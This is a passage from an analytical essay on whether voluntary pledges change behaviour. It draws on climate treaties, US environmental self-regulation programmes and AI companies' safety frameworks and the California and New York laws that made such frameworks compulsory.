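Their alternative, experimentalist governance, begins with a provisional goal and rough agreement that a problem is urgent. Companies, cities and ministries then try their own solutions, on condition that they report the results. Peers compare those results, drop what failed and spread what worked. The parties then tighten or relax the goal based on what they learned, and repeat the process.

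A company could refuse to take part, so the method also needs what Sabel and Victor call a penalty default, a harsh outcome for those who won't cooperate. In an interview, Barbera and Sabel's *Fixing the Climate* (2023), Sabel described how California's air regulator used one against car makers. The regulator threatened to phase in demanding emissions standards over several years and offered to keep discussing whether they were feasible. As long as every company stayed silent, the regulator knew too little to set a good standard. Once the companies expected discussions, competition helped the regulator, because each company hurried to talk before a rival could shape the rules to suit the rival's technology.

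Sabel and Victor's leading example of success is the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Experts expected to find substitutes for only about half the affected products, and the protocol's technical committees worked out the rest sector by sector. China was divided over joining, partly because it had just invested in factories to make the banned substances. According to Sabel, the decisive argument for joining was that China could not otherwise export refrigerators to rich countries. Battistoni, replying to Sabel and Victor in *Boston Review*, found their reliance on Montreal concerning. A chemical company that loses one refrigerant can sell its replacement, whereas an oil company's main asset is the oil.

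This version of the cooperative view is closer to the erosion view than it first appears, because it relies on threats to make pledges work. Sabel and Victor wanted countries to experiment with trade measures against others that made no comparable effort. They also warned, just after the Paris conference, that its organisers had largely ignored the need for effective review. The review they had in mind differs from the grading in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment. That experiment could test whether shaming works but not whether learning does, because the players in Magdeburg already knew the value of every chip.

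### Harstad's trade-off between depth and breadth

Even if participants learn nothing from review, a pledge system may work better than a stricter treaty by attracting more members. Harstad (2020) opens *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining* with Gollier and Tirole's verdict that pledge-and-review is "completely inadequate", and agrees with them as long as membership is fixed.

In Kyoto-style bargaining, each country's offer depends on the others' offers, so the outcome gives every member's interests equal weight. Under pledge and review, each country chooses its own pledge and gives the others' interests a smaller weight, w, between 0 and 1. If a unit is worth 1 to every other member and pledging x units costs x²/2, each of the n members pledges w(n − 1) units beyond what it would have cut anyway, so a smaller w means smaller pledges.

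It also means a country gives up less by joining. A country that leaves avoids its own pledge, but the remaining members then pledge less because they have one fewer partner to consider. A country does at least as well by staying as long as the number of members, n, is no greater than 1 + 2/w. That limit is three at w = 1, as in Barrett's model, and nine at w = ¼.

| Procedure | Members | Pledge per member | Total pledged | Payoff per member |
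|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kyoto-style, nine countries that cannot leave | 9 | 8 | 72 | 32 |
| Kyoto-style, countries free to leave | 3 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Pledge and review at w = ¼, countries free to leave | 9 | 2 | 18 | 14 |

The Kyoto procedure would be much better if all nine countries were certain to take part. If they can leave, pledge and review produces three times the total cuts. Each of its members pledges as much as each of the three members of the Kyoto-style coalition, because the larger membership makes up for the smaller weight.

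Harstad uses the model to explain why governments moved from Kyoto's binding targets, which covered 37 countries, to Paris, where 195 countries made pledges. In the model, if 37 countries are sure to take part under either procedure, they prefer Kyoto's, but if only 28 or fewer are, they prefer pledge and review. Harstad reads the refusal of seven countries to take part in Kyoto's second period as a fall in the number of committed countries, but losing seven would still leave at least 30, which is above the threshold of 28. The European Union, which he counts among the most committed, had exactly 28 members, but he calls the match a coincidence. He also chose w = 1/97 because it yields a coalition of 195, so the figures illustrate the argument rather than test it.

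The larger assumption is that every member promises something beyond business as usual and then does it. Harstad argues, plausibly, that small pledges are easier to keep because a country gains less by breaking them. But a country can participate in the Paris Agreement by filing a plan that describes what it already intended to do, and such a country would add nothing in the model.

### Amodei's race to the top

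Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a similar argument about companies. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, accepts that commercial competition drives a race to the bottom and calls it "very real". He claims that a careful company can set off a competing race to the top, through four channels:

- Recruits: when a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.
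- Customers: their preferences sometimes put similar pressure on rivals.
- Media: coverage sometimes does the same.
- Published methods: other companies can adopt a safety technique once its inventor has described it.

Amodei's claim about recruitment is plausible, because AI companies compete hard for a small number of researchers. But he names no company that changed its conduct and gives no figures, and the conversations he describes are private. His evidence on customers and media is even weaker. The case for all three channels depends on his own account, and he is the chief executive of a company that benefits if people believe it.

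Published methods give outsiders a record to check. Williams and Freund report that many companies modelled their safety frameworks on Anthropic's. They also welcome Anthropic's promise, in its 2026 policy, to make a significant effort to match any rival's more effective safeguards if it can do so at comparable cost. If several companies made the same promise, each would have to try to match the others' improvements, though the cost condition would excuse them from the expensive ones.

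Imitation can also lower standards. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will treat Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment as permission to weaken their own commitments. Amodei concedes that the strategy works best for a company in the lead, but a safety-minded company that takes the lead also speeds up the field it wants to make more careful.

### From one company's framework to law

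The spread of safety frameworks is the best evidence for the cooperative view. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, and eleven other companies followed, many of them around the Paris summit of February 2025, which was the deadline in the Seoul commitments. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, reported from the summit that Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42 had just issued frameworks, and that Google DeepMind had updated its own. Although Anthropic gave the others a model to copy, the timing fits the deadline governments set better than it fits competition for recruits.

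Legislators then made such documents compulsory. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). Newsom called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's RAISE Act followed in December 2025. The main duties in both laws apply to developers with annual revenue of $500 million or more. Lawfare notes that this threshold is meant to spare smaller companies.

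| Instrument | What it requires | Who chooses the safeguards | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework; send risk assessments and incident reports to the state | The company | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish and follow a framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours | The company | Signed; due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
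| EU AI Act | Test the most capable general-purpose models, reduce their systemic risks, secure them and report serious incidents | The company, under the supervision of the EU's AI Office | Duties in force since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| EU code of practice | Signatories write a framework and report on each model | The company, within the code's minimum standards | Published in July 2025; signing is voluntary |

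The EU code is voluntary, though it is often described as a legal requirement. The binding duties are in the AI Act, and signing the code is one way for a company to show that it meets them. The code's commitments go further than those in the other pledges. It names risks that every signatory must assess, and signatories agree to proceed with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, although they still set the level of risk that counts as acceptable.

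SB 53 leaves more to developers, since it does not specify how secure a model's weights must be or which test result should stop a release. It requires a large developer to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework describing how it approaches a list of topics, according to the California Legislature's digest. The developer must also update the framework every year and protect whistleblowers (ZwillGen, 2025).

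Critics of voluntary pledges suspect that they prevent stronger laws, and California's history gives them some support. In 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes how its sponsor returned with a disclosure bill after an expert report stressed transparency. By then most large developers were publishing frameworks, so the new bill required something they already did. But Newsom said he objected to SB 1047 because it singled out models by size and cost rather than by how people would use them. That objection has little to do with pledges, and nobody can say whether a stricter bill would have passed if the companies had promised nothing.

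Wildeford argues that it is normal for voluntary commitments to come before regulation. Airlines adopted safety practices voluntarily before regulators wrote them into law, and a practice that companies have already tried is less likely to misfire when it becomes mandatory. Common practice can also raise the legal standard without a new statute, because a court deciding whether a company was negligent will often look at what its competitors do. But Wildeford questions whether AI has enough time for this, since aviation had decades to make the transition.

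Anthropic, the first company to publish a framework, has since asked for more regulation. In June 2026 its CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote that transparency laws and similar measures "are not enough". He called for mandatory testing for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, and for automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Bills now before Congress would go further than either state law. Anthropic has a commercial interest in such a law, because it would impose costs on rivals that Anthropic already bears. But a company that had made its pledge to avoid regulation would be unlikely to lobby for more of it.

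A harder objection to answer is that only paperwork has spread. Twelve companies have frameworks partly because each could decide what to put in its own. This is the trade-off Harstad describes, in which modest demands bring broad participation. Williams and Freund make a related complaint about Anthropic's new risk reports, which the company mostly grades itself.

A law can make a company's published promises enforceable. Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek a civil penalty if a large developer fails to follow its own framework (Morrison Foerster, 2025), although the maximum is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue. The rule also gives companies a reason to promise less in the document that the state can enforce. Anthropic's decision to keep its compliance document separate from its voluntary policy is consistent with that incentive.

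## The case that pledges mostly record what firms would have done anyway

When companies write their own pledges, a good record of keeping them may show only that they chose easy ones. A company that was about to replace an old boiler can pledge to pollute less, replace the boiler and report success. If most pledges are like this, competition gives companies little reason to break them, and rivals learn little from a kept pledge about how a company would behave if restraint were expensive.

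### Good compliance and shallow promises

Political scientists had this argument about treaties in the 1990s. One group, which its critics called the managerial school, had found that states comply with most international agreements even though hardly anyone punishes violations. The group concluded that states break agreements mainly because of vague wording, weak administration and economic shocks, and that technical help and openness improve compliance more than penalties do.

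Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that states usually comply with treaties but denied that this shows treaties change their behavior. They compared treaties to school orchestras. If a district cuts rehearsals by 75%, its orchestras may still play as few wrong notes as those in a district that made no cuts, because they will choose easier music. Counting wrong notes therefore wouldn't show that the rehearsals were a waste of money. States also choose which treaties to sign, and they rarely spend years negotiating one that they expect to break.

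To judge an agreement, then, one needs to know how far it requires the parties to depart from what they would have done without it, which Downs and colleagues call its depth of cooperation. Suppose two power companies each emit 100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2020. Both are retiring old coal plants, so without any pledge their emissions would fall by 3% a year, to about 74 million tonnes each in 2030. Company A promises a 25% cut by 2030, and Company B promises 40%.

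| Million tonnes in 2030 | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions without a pledge | 74 | 74 |
| Target | 75 | 60 |
| Actual emissions | 74 | 66 |
| Kept its pledge? | Yes | No |
| Additional cut | 0 | 8 |

Company B broke its pledge but emitted eight million tonnes less than it otherwise would have. A ranking by compliance would wrongly place it below Company A, which kept its pledge without changing anything.

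Nobody observes the 74, the level emissions would have reached without the pledge. Downs and colleagues suggest estimating it by using emissions at the time of signing or by extending the earlier trend, and admit that both estimates are crude. The choice matters a great deal, because Company A seems to have made a respectable cut when measured against 2020 emissions.

They also explain why shallow agreements need so little enforcement. In their example, two countries that each charge tariffs of 100% face a prisoner's dilemma over cutting them. The only deterrent to cheating is the other country's threat to abandon the deal. Threatening to do so for two periods is enough to sustain a 5% cut in tariffs, but even a threat to abandon it forever cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the deal as the cuts deepen. The survival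 of small agreements without penalties is therefore not evidence that large ones would survive without them.

Some of the history fits this view. The first US–Soviet agreement on strategic weapons froze the number of land-based missile launchers at roughly the level the two countries already had or were building. The Montreal Protocol, Sabel and Victor's leading example of success, looks less impressive by this standard because most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before countries ratified it. But that concerns the protocol's early years and doesn't settle how much its technical committees achieved later. Governments repeatedly broke the more demanding Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s. The United States converted two battle cruisers into aircraft carriers about 3,000 tons over the limit, and Japan cheated more systematically.

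Hale expects later rounds of pledges to deepen as action becomes cheaper, but Downs and colleagues expected deeper rounds to need stronger enforcement. Their best evidence comes from trade. Members of the postwar tariff agreement used formal sanctions only once. When they agreed to remove more barriers in the 1990s, they also created the World Trade Organization, which authorises retaliation automatically unless every member objects. But Downs and colleagues concede that changes in technology, prices and ideas have done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute resolution combined, which is close to Hale's mechanism. They caution that governments know much less about how to bring about such changes deliberately.

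### Who signs up

Comparing signatories with other companies can give a misleading picture of what a pledge achieved, because companies choose whether to sign. If members cut pollution by 6% a year and outsiders by 4%, the pledge seems to have added two percentage points a year to members' cuts. But if members were already cutting by 6% a year before they signed, the pledge made no difference to their rate.

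Cleaner firms have a reason to join a pledge because they can take credit for work they have already done, while dirtier firms can use membership to deflect blame. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compare membership to insurance because a company can point to it after an accident as proof that it followed accepted practice. A shared code also makes it harder for outsiders to tell careful companies from careless ones.

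When dirtier firms join a pledge, comparing them with non-signatories can bias the results in either direction. They may improve quickly because they haven't yet made the cheapest cuts, or slowly because they joined to avoid making any. Evaluators therefore need to compare signatories with non-signatories of similar size, line of business, past pollution and political pressure. Such comparisons are easier in the United States, where federal law has required many factories to report their toxic emissions since 1987, whether or not they have joined a voluntary programme.

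### The chemical industry's Responsible Care

The US chemical industry launched Responsible Care in the late 1980s, after the leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The industry's trade association made participation a condition of membership and wrote six codes containing more than 100 management practices.

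The codes did not specify how much pollution a company had to cut. One required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", and King and Lenox point out that a company could meet this requirement by using less paper in its offices. The association, whose approach one of its board members described as a velvet glove with no iron fist, let each company grade its own progress.

King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the firms were members in 1990, but they owned about a third of the plants. King and Lenox weighted emissions by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of rubbing alcohol. They compared each plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of its size making similar products.

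Members were dirtier than comparable firms when the programme began, and their scores improved by 0.045 less each year than those of non-members, a small gap next to the typical annual swing of about 0.4. The gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time, but that test depends on the few firms that joined or left during the period, so it could easily miss a real effect. The study is good evidence that members did not outperform non-members, but weaker evidence that membership made them worse.

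The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions still fell by nearly half over the period. But after 1990 the annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by only about 2 among members. A company that credited Responsible Care for its falling emissions would therefore probably have been wrong about the cause.

Another possible explanation is that Responsible Care drew public attention to the companies outside it and pushed them to improve. If so, comparing members with non-members would make the programme's success look like a failure. King and Lenox raise this possibility, and they cannot rule it out with their data.

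### The 33/50 programme

In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked companies to help reduce emissions of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. About 1,300 companies agreed. They did not have to set targets of their own, and they could drop out without penalty. The EPA announced that the country had reached the 50% goal in 1994, a year early.

The agency measured both goals from 1988, so cuts that companies made in the three years before it invited them to join also counted. Two of the 17 chemicals damage the ozone layer, and manufacturers already had to phase them out under the Montreal Protocol.

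Researchers disagree about whether the programme made any difference. According to Innes and Sam's *Voluntary Pollution Reductions* (2008), Khanna and Damon found in 1999 that it had reduced pollution significantly, but Vidovic and Khanna replied in 2007 that the effect disappeared after accounting for changes that affected every firm in a given year.

In *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?*, Vidovic and Khanna (2011) studied 2,034 plants belonging to 197 companies that had all joined the program. They compared the plants that had made their own commitment to the EPA with those that hadn't. Emissions of the 17 chemicals fell, but a plant's commitment had no detectable effect on its emissions.

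This design controls for many differences between companies that join and companies that don't, but it cannot detect a pledge's effect across a whole company. If head office joined and then ordered cuts at every plant, the committed and uncommitted plants would improve together, and the pledge would appear to have had no effect. Bi and Khanna, who included plants whose parent companies had never joined, did find a significant reduction. The record of 33/50 is best treated as unresolved, and it does not establish the success that the EPA's headline figure suggests.

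### Early and late joiners in Climate Challenge

The electric utilities' Climate Challenge produced the clearest evidence that the same pledge can mean different things to different signatories. The US Department of Energy and the industry set up the programme in the mid-1990s, when the Clinton administration was considering limits on greenhouse gases. Each utility chose its own commitment for 2000 and could leave without penalty. The head of the main trade association said the industry would run such programmes "while opposing government and international mandates".

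Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2009), in *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, studied 132 large utilities, of which 62 joined a voluntary agreement at an official ceremony in March 1995, 21 joined later and 49 stayed out. Delmas and Montes-Sancho first estimated how likely each utility was to join, given its size, politics and past investment. They then used those estimates to explain each utility's carbon dioxide emissions per unit of electricity from 1996 to 2000.

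Participants as a whole reduced their emissions rate by only 1.6% relative to outsiders, a difference that was not statistically significant. Early joiners, however, reduced theirs by 14.1%. The direction of that result is more trustworthy than its size, because the article's own example shows an early joiner's rate falling from 0.69 to 0.204 tonnes per megawatt-hour, a cut of 70%.

Utilities that joined early came from states whose members of Congress voted for more environmental laws, and they spent more on dealing with regulators. They were also more prominent in their local markets and had invested more in pollution controls, while late joiners had invested less than even the utilities that stayed out. By October 1996 the government was announcing that participants had pledged to cut or offset 44 million tonnes of emissions, so a latecomer could share in the credit without adding much.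 Staying out could also bring bad publicity, as when a campaign group listed Virginia Power among the worst polluters partly because it had not joined.

The early joiners are the best evidence from these three programmes that pledges do more than record existing plans. But political pressure might have led them to make the same cuts without signing. Delmas and Montes-Sancho tried to correct for that, but no statistical correction can fully separate the effect of a pledge from the effect of the political pressure that produced it.

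### What the more successful programmes had

A 2008 meta-analysis by Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides found that participants in voluntary environmental programmes did not, on the whole, improve more than non-participants. Individual studies disagree. In *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) list several that found real reductions, and add that the negative findings come mainly from 33/50, the early years of Responsible Care and a programme for ski resorts, all of which relied on participants to vouch for their own performance.

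The American nuclear industry did better. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, its companies set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. King and Lenox cite Joseph Rees, who credited the institute with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. The institute twice gave the federal regulator its assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. The industry also had few companies, and regulation shielded them from much of the usual competition. Companies that cannot easily take one another's customers have less to lose by being careful, so the industry's success also fits the view that competition erodes pledges.

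Penalties can greatly improve compliance, as the rules for oil tankers show. International limits on dumping oil at sea had little success from 1954 to 1978. A new agreement then required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, which inspectors could see, and allowed ports to detain ships without the right certificate. Detention cost an operator about $20,000 a day, and Downs and colleagues report that compliance became almost perfect. Both the old and new rules were treaty obligations rather than voluntary pledges, so legal force alone does not explain the difference.

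Outside audits seem to help in some cases. ISO 14001 is an international standard for how companies manage their environmental impact, and certification requires an independent audit. *Resolving Information Asymmetries in Markets*, a study of thousands of US factories, found that cleaner companies were more likely to adopt the standard and that they improved further afterward.

Responsible Care then provided a direct test, because the association added an outside audit to a programme that had run without one. According to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry responded to King and Lenox by saying it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and would require outside verification of a new security programme. The association launched certification in 2005, and every member had to complete its audits by the end of 2007.

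The audits had no statistically discernible effect on emissions. In the published version of their study, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) compared members' plants with other chemical plants before and after the audits were introduced, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. The result held under several different assumptions about why firms joined.

The most likely reason is that the auditors certified only that a company had a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals, and the company still chose the goals. ISO 14001 works in much the same way, so its better results may be partly due to selection, since companies that volunteer for an audit probably differ from companies whose trade association imposes one. Certification also came without a believable threat of expulsion. According to Vidovic and colleagues, critics doubted that the association would ever expel a member,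 because it never had.

Government rules also came to cover most of the activities that Responsible Care required, rising from only 13% of them in 1988 to 75% by 2002. A company that did the same things throughout would have gone from exceeding its legal duties to mostly just meeting them. What the pledge adds beyond the law can therefore shrink even if nobody weakens the text or breaks a promise.

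### When a cheap promise becomes expensive

Circumstances can also turn an easy pledge into a demanding one. If the price of gas rises and Company A keeps its coal plants open, its emissions without a pledge might be 90 million tonnes in 2030 instead of 74. The same target of 75 would then require a cut of 15 million tonnes, which its directors never agreed to make. They would probably rewrite the target, and to an outsider it would look as if a serious commitment had eroded. Downs and colleagues think political leaders plan for such moments in trade agreements by keeping penalties low enough to allow "self-interested defection when circumstances demand it".

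If this view is right, AI companies would mostly keep promises to publish a document or run tests they already run. Promises to pause would also seem secure while every model is far from the danger threshold, because until then they don't require companies to do anything differently. A company would back away from its promise to pause when its own model gets close to the threshold.

If competition erodes pledges, companies should retreat from them after a rival gains ground. This can be hard to distinguish from a company retreating because its own model has reached the threshold, since its competitors are usually close behind. Two less common cases would be more informative. A company with a clear lead might rewrite its promise just as its own model reached the threshold, which would support the view that it had promised only what it would have done anyway. Erosion would gain support if a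 company weakened its promise after a rival did, while its own models were still far from the threshold.

Conduct is a better test than timing. If competition erodes pledges, a company should become more careful after it signs and less careful later. If pledges merely record existing plans, its conduct should change little when it signs or withdraws. A study of net-zero banks' lending set out to check this. A single costly act, such as delaying a profitable release for months because safeguards were not ready, would count against the view that pledges merely record existing plans.

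Researchers will struggle to run such a test on AI companies. King and Lenox could compare members with more than a thousand non-member firms, using emissions data that the law required both groups to report. Most leading AI developers have signed some pledge, which leaves few for comparison, and the scores that researchers gave them for the White House commitments measure compliance, not whether the commitments changed what the companies did.

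The order of events still gives a little evidence of what the Seoul pledge changed. The pledge can't explain Anthropic's safety framework, which came first, but it may explain the frameworks that other companies published around its deadline. The timing doesn't show whether the pledge also changed how those companies tested their models.

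## Have countries kept their climate pledges?

Thirty-eight industrialised countries negotiated emissions targets under the Kyoto Protocol for 2008 to 2012. The United States never ratified the protocol, and Canada withdrew. *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol* (Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen, 2016) finds, using the final emissions data, that the other 36 all complied. Only nine of them emitted more than their targets allowed, and they covered the excess with carbon credits and allowances from abroad.

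The Kyoto Protocol's targets were legally binding rather than voluntary, but they are a good place to start because they have the best compliance record in climate policy, and much of that compliance had little to do with climate policy.

### Kyoto and the Soviet collapse

Together, the 36 countries beat their targets by 2.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year (a unit that counts other greenhouse gases as the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect). Most of this surplus was "hot air". Kyoto generally set targets relative to 1990 emissions, just before heavy industry collapsed across the former Eastern Bloc, so Russia, Ukraine and their neighbours received far more allowances than they needed. Shishlov and colleagues estimated the hot air at 2.2 billion tonnes a year, and found that the rules for counting forests and land use contributed another 0.4 billion. Removing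 only one of these would still have left a surplus. Without both, the countries would have fallen 0.2 billion tonnes short, which the 0.3 billion tonnes of credits from projects in developing countries could only just have covered.

The timing makes it hard to credit the protocol for the Eastern Bloc's cuts. CEEW, an Indian research organisation, calculates that emissions there had already fallen 38% between 1990 and 1997, the year governments adopted Kyoto, and were about 39% below their base level by 2019. Other developed countries had cut theirs by only 3.7% by 2019. The 2008 financial crisis also helped lower emissions, with the European Union's falling by about 7% in 2009 alone.

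The perfect record also covers only the countries that stayed in the treaty. Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6% below 1990 levels, but in 2009 they were about 17% above. In December 2011 its environment minister, Peter Kent, announced that Canada would withdraw. He put the cost of complying at about C$14 billion and argued that a treaty without the United States and China could not work. Canada sells most of its exports to the United States, so it had reason to worry about costs that American firms did not face. It had missed its target for years before it withdrew, which is the order the erosion view predicts.

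### The 2020 targets from Copenhagen

The voluntary targets that countries announced around the Copenhagen summit had mixed results among the largest emitters, by official figures.

| Party | Pledge for 2020 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 20% below 1990 | Met before the pandemic: about 24% below in 2019 |
| China | Emissions per unit of GDP 40–45% below 2005 | Met: about 48% below |
| United States | About 17% below 2005 | About 13% below in 2019, about 21% below in 2020 |
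| Canada | 17% below 2005 | Missed: about 9% below, even in the pandemic |
| Japan | 25% below 1990, if other major emitters joined in | Replaced in 2013 by 3.8% below 2005, which it met |

The EU and the United States would get the same compliance score, although the United States met its target under a president who had abandoned the policies meant to achieve it. Power companies had spent years switching from coal to cheaper gas, and the pandemic closed the remaining gap. Japan retreated from its old target, which relied on nuclear power, because it shut down its nuclear plants after the Fukushima accident in 2011, not because of competition.

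Researchers at University College London and Tsinghua University compared 34 countries' emissions with their 2009 pledges. Fifteen countries met their pledges, twelve failed, and seven fell in between because they had cut emissions at home partly by importing goods whose production emitted carbon elsewhere. According to Fast Company Middle East, the countries that failed did so mainly because incomes and populations grew, while those that succeeded had expanded clean energy and moved away from coal. These factors explain why emissions rose or fell, but not why some governments did more than others to offset growth.

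Compliance is also weak evidence of additionality, as the example of the two power companies showed. *Climate-Change Pledges, Actions and Outcome* compares countries that signed Kyoto or the Copenhagen Accord with countries that did not. Several signatories missed their targets, but signing was followed by significant reductions relative to the non-signatories. This is the best evidence in the national record that pledges have some effect. The estimated size of the effect is less reliable, because the comparison can only partly correct for differences between the governments that chose to sign and those that did not.

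### Three gaps under Paris

A country is failing to keep its climate pledge only if its policies won't deliver what it promised. People who say that countries are "failing to meet Paris" may mean this, but they may also mean that countries promised too little or filed their promises late.

The largest gap is between the pledges and the temperature goal. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) concluded in its October 2026 Emissions Gap Report that warming will now exceed 1.5°C. To minimize the overshoot and return to 1.5°C by 2100, the world would have to cut emissions by 45% between 2025 and 2035. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that current pledges would cut emissions by 11–15% if every country fully met them. According to UNEP's summary, reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), emissions in 2035 would then be 16 billion tonnes above the path back to 1.5°C and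 6 billion tonnes above a path that keeps warming below 2°C.

The gap between policies and pledges is much smaller. Renewable Matter's *Emissions Gap Report 2026* gives UNEP's projections as 2.8°C of warming by 2100 under current policies and 2.6°C if countries fully implement their NDCs. Climate Action Tracker's independent assessment, *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), has almost the same figures. The group made similar estimates when governments adopted the Paris Agreement.

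| Projection of warming by 2100 | Current policies | NDCs delivered in full |
|---|---|---|
| Climate Action Tracker, December 2015 | 3.6°C | 2.7°C |
| UNEP, November 2025 | 2.8°C | 2.3–2.5°C |
| UNEP, October 2026 | 2.8°C | 2.6°C |
| Climate Action Tracker, November 2026 | 2.7°C | 2.6°C |

Climate Action Tracker's projection of warming under current policies has fallen by 0.9°C since 2015, so policies have now caught up with the original pledges. Its projection of warming under countries' pledges has barely changed, which suggests that new rounds of pledges have not gone much further than earlier ones, despite hopes that they would.

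These comparisons are rough because the methods change. IIASA, an Austrian research institute that contributed to UNEP's 2025 report, notes that 0.1°C of that year's apparent improvement came from changes in method. UNEP's projection for the pledges got worse in 2026, partly because of the US withdrawal and partly because UNEP revised its estimates of past emissions. The new NDCs made almost no difference.

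A small gap between policies and pledges can also mean that the pledges were easy. When a target allows more emissions than a country's policies would produce anyway, Climate Action Tracker uses the policy projection instead. A country with such a target can keep its pledge without doing anything more. Conversely, some countries have fallen behind because they promised more. NewClimate Institute's *Greenhouse gas mitigation scenarios for major emitting countries* (2021) rated 16 of 26 countries as on track, or close to it, for their earlier NDCs, but only ten for their current ones.

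The third gap is between deadlines and submissions. The Paris Agreement strictly requires countries to file a plan, and most have filed late. Carbon Brief found at the time that only 45 parties, with about 28% of global emissions, had submitted new or updated NDCs by the end of 2020. In the next round, 95% of countries missed the February 2025 deadline, according to Tandon and Keating (2025), in *UNEP*. China, India and the EU also missed the UN's later cut-off of 30 September for its annual assessment, according to bne IntelliNews' *UN forecasts 10% drop in emissions by 2035*. The 64 countries that had filed by then produced about a third of global emissions. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) put the share at 63% for 60 parties because it also counted targets that governments had announced but not yet filed. By October 2026, about two-thirds of countries had submitted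 new plans.

Late filing is weak evidence of erosion. Some governments blamed the pandemic for missing the 2020 deadline, and the EU was late in 2025 because its members could not agree on a target. But peer review is unlikely to put much pressure on the largest emitters when they file after it has begun.

### Did others follow the United States out?

The United States has abandoned climate agreements three times, which makes it the best available test of whether one large country's defection causes others to defect. President George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol in March 2001, objecting that it exempted China and India and would seriously harm the US economy. President Trump announced in 2017 that the country would leave the Paris Agreement, and President Biden rejoined in 2021. Trump ordered a second withdrawal in January 2025, which took effect on 27 January 2026, according to Climate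 Resource's *One year on* (2026).

The first withdrawal, by the United States, did the most damage to other countries' promises. The Kyoto Protocol could then enter into force only if enough of the remaining large emitters ratified it. Japan, Canada and Russia used that leverage to win more generous credits for their forests, and all three ratified. A decade later, Canada left the protocol, and Japan and Russia refused targets for the second commitment period. Canada and Japan both objected that the protocol covered neither the United States nor China.

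The Paris Agreement held up better. Hale noted that the other major emitters reaffirmed their commitments in 2017. But Carbon Brief found that many of the new plans due in 2020 were no more ambitious than the first ones, and some were weaker. Brazil, for example, kept the same percentage target but applied it to a higher estimate of its past emissions, which allowed it to emit more. It could have done this even if the United States had stayed in the agreement.

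After the second withdrawal, some governments did cite competitiveness while weakening their plans:

- Canada suspended its 2026 sales target for electric cars in September 2025, in a package of help for industries hit by US tariffs.
- New Zealand lowered its 2050 target for methane in October 2025. Its ministers had been arguing since 2024 that charging farmers for emissions would send jobs and production overseas.
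- EU governments agreed in November 2025 to cut emissions by 90% by 2040, but let foreign credits supply up to five percentage points of the cut, where the European Commission had proposed three. Several of them had pressed for concessions to protect industry.

So competitive pressure does affect climate ministers, but it is harder to show that the US exit caused it. New Zealand made its argument before the exit, and Canada was responding to tariffs it would have faced even if the United States had stayed in the Paris Agreement. Climate Action Tracker says collective climate action has stalled for five years in a row, so the stall began while the United States was a member and was preparing the largest climate law in its history. The group estimates that removing the US targets adds only 0.06–0.07°C to projected warming. One country's retreat influenced others more under Kyoto, where countries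 had accepted binding limits partly in exchange for one another's, than under Paris, where each had chosen its own.

### How much production moved

Economists measure carbon leakage as the share of an emissions cut that is offset by higher emissions abroad. At a leakage rate of 14%, countries that cut 100 tonnes at home cause 14 extra tonnes elsewhere, so global emissions still fall by 86 tonnes.

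The 14% figure is the average from Branger and Quirion's 2014 review of 25 studies, most of which simulated the world economy with and without a carbon price. The estimates typically ranged from 5% to 25%. The simulated results depend heavily on how easily the modeller assumes buyers switch to foreign steel or cement.

Studies of actual trade disagree. Aichele and Felbermayr (2015) compared trade between pairs of countries before and after one of them took on a Kyoto target, and found that the target increased the carbon embodied in imports from countries without targets by about 8%. But Naegele and Zaklan (2019) found no evidence of leakage in European manufacturing under the EU's emissions trading system, which makes factories hold an allowance for each tonne they emit.

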